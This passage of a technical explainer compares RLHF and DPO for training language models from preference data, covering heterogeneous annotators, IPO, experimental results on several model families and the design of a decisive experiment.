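They find one difference between the methods. Their bound for RLHF requires the data to cover the responses of a single good policy, while their bound for DPO requires coverage of every policy in the class. However, they analyse a pessimistic version of RLHF, which picks the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. Ordinary RLHF does not do this, so the result does not show that fitting a separate reward model makes RLHF more resistant to bad labels.

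### Annotators with different tastes

Even if every annotator follows Bradley–Terry, their pooled choices may not, and the reward that fits those choices may differ from the average of the annotators' rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The last row of the table shows the best fit to their pooled choices.

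| Reward | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Learned from pooled choices | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of comparisons with long summaries, because readers of type A choose medium 5% of the time and the other two types choose it 73% of the time. They also beat short summaries 50.3% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the policies trained by RLHF and DPO both produce medium summaries 36% of the time, whereas the optimal policy for the average reward would produce them 2% of the time. The sigmoid causes this by compressing type A's strong preference for long summaries, much as it did with the nearly unanimous choice of soup on cold days.

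The pooled choices in this example satisfy the triangle condition exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem. A better algorithm could not solve it from one anonymous comparison per person either, because a population of identical readers who each valued medium summaries 0.013 more than the other summaries would produce the same data, and for them medium would be the right choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that learning the average reward from anonymous comparisons is impossible in general.

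They also show that DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by Borda count, a response's average win rate against the other responses sampled for the dataset, and note that similar reasoning applies to RLHF. The ranking can therefore change with how often each response is sampled. Suppose half of the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. If the third response makes up 2% of the samples and the other two are equally common, the second response also ranks highest by Borda count. If the third makes up 4%, the first response ranks highest.

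Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. People's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter $b$ sets how sharply their choices depend on them. RLHF and DPO are equivalent in this setting, which assumes a fully expressive policy. Their distortion is at least about $b$ for large $b$ when the policy can move any distance from the reference, and it can grow exponentially in $b$ when the policy must stay near the reference. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in direct comparisons, has a distortion of about $b/2$ in both cases. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each person supplies only one comparison.

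Direct and two-stage training do differ when developers know each annotator's type and every type labels every pair. In two-stage training, developers can then use all the labels by fitting one reward model per type, averaging the rewards and training a policy on the average. Shirali and colleagues construct a direct loss that also finds the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. It works because, when the types answer independently, the log-odds of a unanimous vote equal the sum of the types' reward differences. In the summary example, the three types would agree on only about 7% of comparisons if all pairs were equally common. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct loss can use the other pairs and still learn the right policy. Separate reward models can use them, but developers have to train and store one for each type.

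### Near-certain preferences

Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a misspelt word, and 99.9% of people choose the clean one. Under Bradley–Terry, this corresponds to a reward difference of 6.9. If 95% of people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the difference is only 2.9. Near-unanimous agreement produces a large reward difference even when the issue matters little to people.

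Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO's KL penalty weakens when one response always beats another. The fitted reward gap between the two then grows without limit, as it does when each pair has a single label, so the optimal policy never produces the loser, whatever the value of $\beta$. Small samples can create this situation by chance. A response that people prefer 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning three comparisons in a row. In a simulation with three responses, where each pair appeared once and the results gave a consistent ranking, DPO converged to always choosing the top response at every $\beta$ tested.

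RLHF may avoid this outcome because developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. If the reward model scores the winner 3 points above the loser and the reference policy is equally likely to produce either, the RLHF policy chooses the winner 95% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 65% at $\beta=5$. The KL penalty still constrains the policy because the reward model underfits the labels.

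A reward model trained without such limits has the same problem as DPO, so having two stages does not by itself provide this protection. Proposition 4 does not cover this case because no finite best fit exists. The simulations by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare DPO with their own alternative and do not include RLHF, so they do not show how large RLHF's advantage is.

### Identity preference optimisation

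Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), drops the conversion from probabilities to log-odds. It maximises a policy's average win rate against the responses in the dataset, minus the KL penalty. Since a win rate cannot exceed one, the penalty keeps its force even when preferences are certain. In terms of the implicit reward, the loss for each comparison is proportional to

$$\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

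DPO's loss always falls as the preferred response's lead in implicit reward grows, whereas IPO penalises a lead above one half. If one of two responses is always preferred and the reference policy gives both equal probability, the policy trained with IPO chooses the preferred response with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$.

However, IPO is biased if Bradley–Terry is correct. For two responses whose true rewards differ by 2, it learns a difference of 0.38 even with perfect labels. With $\beta=1$ and an even reference policy, this error lowers the regularised value by 0.26, about 40 times the reduction that the 10% of coin-flip labels causes for RLHF and DPO. A smaller $\beta$ could correct the error for one pair, but no single $\beta$ corrects every pair because win rates compress large reward differences more than small ones.

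Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested preferences with a cycle. Response A beat each of three others 75% of the time. Those three formed a cycle, in which response B beat one of the others 99% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO favoured A and DPO favoured B. By the Borda count result, DPO would also rank A first if it were trained exactly on equally frequent pairs, because A's average win rate against the others is 75% and B's is 50%. The difference probably came from the sampled data or unfinished training.

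IPO gives the policy a different goal from DPO's, but developers could pursue that goal in two stages by using the average win rate as the reward in reinforcement learning. IPO's advantage over DPO therefore comes from its goal rather than from direct training. Sampling new pairs during training changes the goal again. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that minimising the IPO loss on online comparisons amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play, which is also the goal of Nash learning. In the symmetric cycle of A, B and C, that equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third.

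## What experiments on language models show

In experiments on language models, DPO has performed better in some settings and RLHF in others. Limited model classes could explain many of these results, but so could differences in tuning, data, computation or sampling. Shi and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of limited model classes by using a small model and a known reward. Larger comparisons used more realistic tasks but usually varied several factors at once.

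### Four cases with a known reward

Shi and colleagues ran these tests with GPT-2 Large and used the harmlessness model mentioned earlier as the true reward. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 5,000 questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, to get a starting model. They then trained policies on 10,000 prompts, evaluated them on 2,000, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

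The experiments restricted a model by freezing some of its layers, so that training could not change their weights. A partly frozen network can express only some of the functions that the full network can. The restricted policy had the first half of its blocks frozen. The restricted reward model had everything frozen except the last block and the layer that outputs the score. In the cases with a realizable reward, RLHF used the true reward instead of a learned one.

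| Case | Reward used by RLHF | Trainable part of the policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes contain the truth | True reward | All layers | RLHF, increasingly so with larger rewards |
| Only the policy class is too small | True reward | Second half | RLHF |
| Only the reward class is too small | Learned by a mostly frozen network | All layers | DPO |
| Both classes are too small | Learned by a mostly frozen network | Second half | DPO |

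The middle two rows agree with the propositions. In the last row the theory allows either outcome, and Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win to a particularly weak reward model. They plot the results but do not state the size of the gaps.

Freezing layers makes a model class smaller but does not show whether the class contains the truth. GPT-2 Large might be unable to represent the optimal policy even with every layer trainable, so the names of the four cases rest partly on assumption.

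### What these tests say about offline DPO

In all four cases, Shi and colleagues trained online DPO, using exact preference probabilities from the true reward as labels. Their version of RLHF also trained on pairs from the current policy. For stability, they replaced PPO with a squared-error loss that fits differences in implicit reward to differences in reward. This loss is a reasonable substitute for PPO because, as shown earlier, each step that reduces the error also increases the regularised value.

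When RLHF had the true reward, it and online DPO had the same information and sampled responses in the same way. The only difference was that RLHF fitted reward differences and online DPO fitted preference probabilities. RLHF did better when the policy was restricted, which supports the claim that online DPO can fall short of the best available policy. The experiment did not include offline DPO, which might have fallen short by more.

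In the tests with a weak reward model, DPO also had the better training signal noted earlier, because the reward model was trained on a fixed dataset. If that dataset kept its original labels, they also came from a different judge than the one that scored the policies. Two-stage RLHF could have lost for the same reasons even with a larger reward model. A test of the proposition about offline DPO would have to train both methods on the same fixed comparisons.

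### Larger rewards and smaller datasets

When both classes were supposed to contain the truth, Shi and colleagues multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 or 4, so a reward difference of 1 before scaling gave a preference probability of 60%, 73% or 98%. RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the scale, as they expected, because the sigmoid flattens at large reward differences.

Under exact optimisation, however, both methods would return the optimal policy at every scale. The gap therefore means either that online DPO had not finished learning after three rounds of training or that the full network could not represent the optimal policy, and the experiment does not show which.

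The test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, described earlier, did use offline DPO. Shi and colleagues ran it with two sets of labels, one marking the better response and the other the safer one, and all the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. The explicit reward model's advantage on small datasets appeared with both sets of labels. The test compared only how well the models judged responses, so it does not show whether RLHF would have turned the better reward model into a better policy.

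### Early results in which DPO beat PPO

The original DPO experiments also included a task with a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They generated four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and compared every pair, which gave 150,000 comparisons. In every pair, they labelled the continuation with the higher classifier score as preferred. The reward model for PPO also started from GPT-2 Large.

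DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. Shi and colleagues cite this as support for the case with a weak reward model, because the reward model was trained for only three passes through the data. But PPO also did worse than DPO when it trained on the classifier's own scores instead of the reward model's.

A limited reward class cannot explain this second result. With the true reward, exact reinforcement learning would do at least as well as DPO, so PPO must have failed to reach the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues tried both a standard implementation and one with normalised rewards and extra tuning, so default settings alone do not explain the failure.

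They also trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. When the same models summarised news articles, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

People preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions specified a concise summary, but only 47% with simpler instructions. Rafailov and colleagues found that with the simpler instructions, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They did not vary the size of the reward model or the policy in this experiment, so it gives little evidence about mis-specification.

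### Dialogue and code in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reached the opposite conclusion after tuning PPO more carefully. They trained Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons of chatbot responses. GPT-4 rated PPO's responses better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30% and the rest as ties. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still uses these figures in 2026 to illustrate DPO's weaker performance.

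A second dataset, SafeRLHF, had separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The model trained with DPO at first gave safe responses 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the one trained with PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the dataset raised the DPO rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses, and then pairs with two safe ones, raised the rate to 95.8%. Much of the original gap therefore came from the data and the starting model.

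Iterative DPO, with preferences labelled by a learned reward model, reached 99.9% safety but was less helpful than PPO. Its helpfulness score was −2.96 relative to a published model, while PPO scored +1.69. Xu and colleagues replaced the reference policy after every round, which weakens the KL penalty as rounds accumulate. This may have let safety improve while helpfulness fell.

They also trained Code Llama models to solve programming problems. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, while iterative DPO used the test results to label pairs. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved with at least one of five programs. Each PPO row adds a change to the row above.

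| Training method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, basic settings | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO, normalised learning signal | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| PPO, larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| PPO, slowly updated reference policy | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

With basic settings, PPO would have performed clearly worse than iterative DPO. The reward and network were the same in every PPO row, so tuning alone reversed the ranking. The last change also altered the objective, because the KL penalty no longer measured distance from a fixed reference policy.

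Shi and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that RLHF does better with a perfect reward. The reward was perfect in the programming tasks but not in SafeRLHF, where PPO used a learned reward. But DPO had another problem on the programming tasks, because its loss has no finite minimum, however large the policy class is, when a correct program is always preferred to an incorrect one.

On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, offline DPO solved none and often produced meaningless code, while the supervised model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. DPO used the correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. Its failure resembles the likelihood displacement described earlier. A limited policy class may have contributed to these results, but the experiments do not show how much.

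### The same labels and a larger reward model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the data more closely. They trained Tülu 2, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, on five preference datasets. DPO and PPO used the same labelled comparisons, although PPO also generated new responses. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher with all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7.

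PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. In a wider test of 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

Ivison and colleagues then replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. Selecting the best of 16 responses from the starting model improved scores by 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and 10.3 with the larger. After PPO training, however, the larger reward model raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of gains in mathematics. DPO had scored 61.0 on the same data.

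If the size of the reward class had been the main limit on PPO, the larger reward model should have helped more. PPO may have failed to use the better scores, or the policy may have been the limit. The larger reward model also had more knowledge from pretraining, so the test changed more than the size of the reward class.

With Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1. PPO scored 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. (One sentence in the paper states that DPO did better in this test, which contradicts these scores.) Adding unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training reduced its score to 58.9, well below DPO's.

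### Recent tests of online sampling

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, from Meta, separated the effect of the training loss from the effect of where the responses came from. It compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the policies started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems. For general instructions, an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

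The offline policy was trained only on responses from the starting model. Other runs updated the model that generated the responses after every ten steps or every step. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, all in per cent. The researchers trained separate policies for mathematics and for instruction following.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
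|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every ten steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly in mathematics, and both beat offline DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, online DPO scored 30 points higher than offline DPO. Both used the same source of labels, so fresh responses are a better explanation for most of the gap than a weakness in the DPO loss. This is consistent with the online comparison by Tang and colleagues described earlier. However, none of these DPO runs learned directly from human comparisons, so the test provides little evidence about what the first stage of RLHF gains or loses.

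He and colleagues included that first stage in their 2026 experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the RLHF policies with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, another method that compares several sampled responses. The first two columns of results in the table are averages over three seeds for policies trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-5.2 judged the win rates against the supervised starting model, and a separate reward model not used in training gave the reward scores.

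| Method | HH-RLHF win rate (%) | HH-RLHF reward score | UltraFeedback win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3 | 6.56 | 69.1 |
| Online DPO | 81.7 | 7.55 | 68.9 |
| PPO | 80.9 | 7.84 | 72.5 |
| RLOO | 84.6 | 8.59 | 69.2 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 8.15 | 74.2 |

The results for offline DPO, PPO and GRPO show no clear overall winner. On HH-RLHF, GPT-5.2 rated DPO above PPO and GRPO, but the independent reward model scored DPO lowest. PPO's win rate on HH-RLHF was 3.4 points below DPO's, but it had a standard deviation of 3.0 points between seeds. On UltraFeedback, PPO and GRPO were ahead of DPO.

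He and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. When online DPO and RLHF used the same reward model, their trade-offs between reward and divergence were almost identical. This suggests that the choice of loss matters little once the sampling and labels are the same.

The starting model can also change the ranking. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer adults and children differently. DPO learned to prefer GPT-5.1's responses over the policy's own. A reinforcement learning baseline used a larger model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

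When training started from the original model, DPO won 46.9% of decided comparisons against that model, and reinforcement learning won 72.4%. When training started from a model already fine-tuned on the GPT-5.1 responses, DPO won 82.0% and reinforcement learning won 73.8%. The fine-tuning probably made the preferred responses less unusual for the policy, as it seems to have done in the SafeRLHF experiment. But the two methods learned from different judges and different responses, so the result does not isolate the effect of using DPO.

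### Which methods developers use

Developers have used both methods in well-known models. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO with a reward model. In the same year, Ivison and colleagues listed Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among strong models trained with DPO. In 2025, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* described DPO and GRPO as the standard methods. These accounts are too general and too old to show how laboratories train their latest models.

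Developers can also combine the approaches by using a reward model to label pairs for online DPO, but the result still depends on what the reward model can represent.

Adoption is weak evidence of which method produces better policies. OpenAI described its use of PPO for InstructGPT in 2022, a year before DPO appeared, so it could not have chosen between them. A team might also reasonably choose DPO because it needs fewer computing resources, even if RLHF would produce a slightly better model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that standard RLHF keeps four models in memory during training, while DPO needs two. They recommend DPO when resources are limited and RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning.

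### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would need a true reward whose relation to both the policy class and the reward model class is known. Researchers could fine-tune every layer of a language model and define the true reward as the implicit reward of the resulting policy, so that a policy with every layer trainable could represent the optimum. They could then restrict the policy by freezing layers, and measure the resulting error by fitting the restricted policy to exact preference probabilities on a very large set of pairs. Fitting each reward model in the same way would show how closely it can match the true reward.

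The researchers would then vary the trainable parts of the reward model and the policy independently. At each combination of sizes, every method should start from the same reference policy and the same labelled comparisons. Several training runs would help separate the possible causes of a gap:

| Method | New responses during training | Source of new labels or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | None |
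| Two-stage RLHF | Yes | Reward model fitted to the original comparisons |
| Online DPO | Yes | The same fixed reward model |
| Online DPO | Yes | True preference probabilities |
| RLHF with a refitted reward model | Yes | True preference probabilities |

The first two rows compare the standard methods. The second and third differ only in how they use the reward model's scores, so a performance gap between them would suggest that the loss or the optimiser is responsible. The methods in the last two rows both receive new information about preferences, so the comparison is fairer than if only DPO received it.

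Each method should have the same total compute budget for training and tuning, rather than the same number of training steps, because generating responses takes a lot of computation. The researchers should repeat the experiment at several budgets. They should also increase the number of preference comparisons until the results stop changing, to distinguish the effects of too little data from the limits of the model classes. Because the true reward and the policies' probabilities are known, they could estimate the regularised value from sampled responses without using another language model as a judge.

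Researchers should also run reinforcement learning with the true reward. If DPO scores higher, as it did in the sentiment experiment, the reinforcement learning has not found the best available policy. They would have to fix that before drawing conclusions about the size of the model classes.
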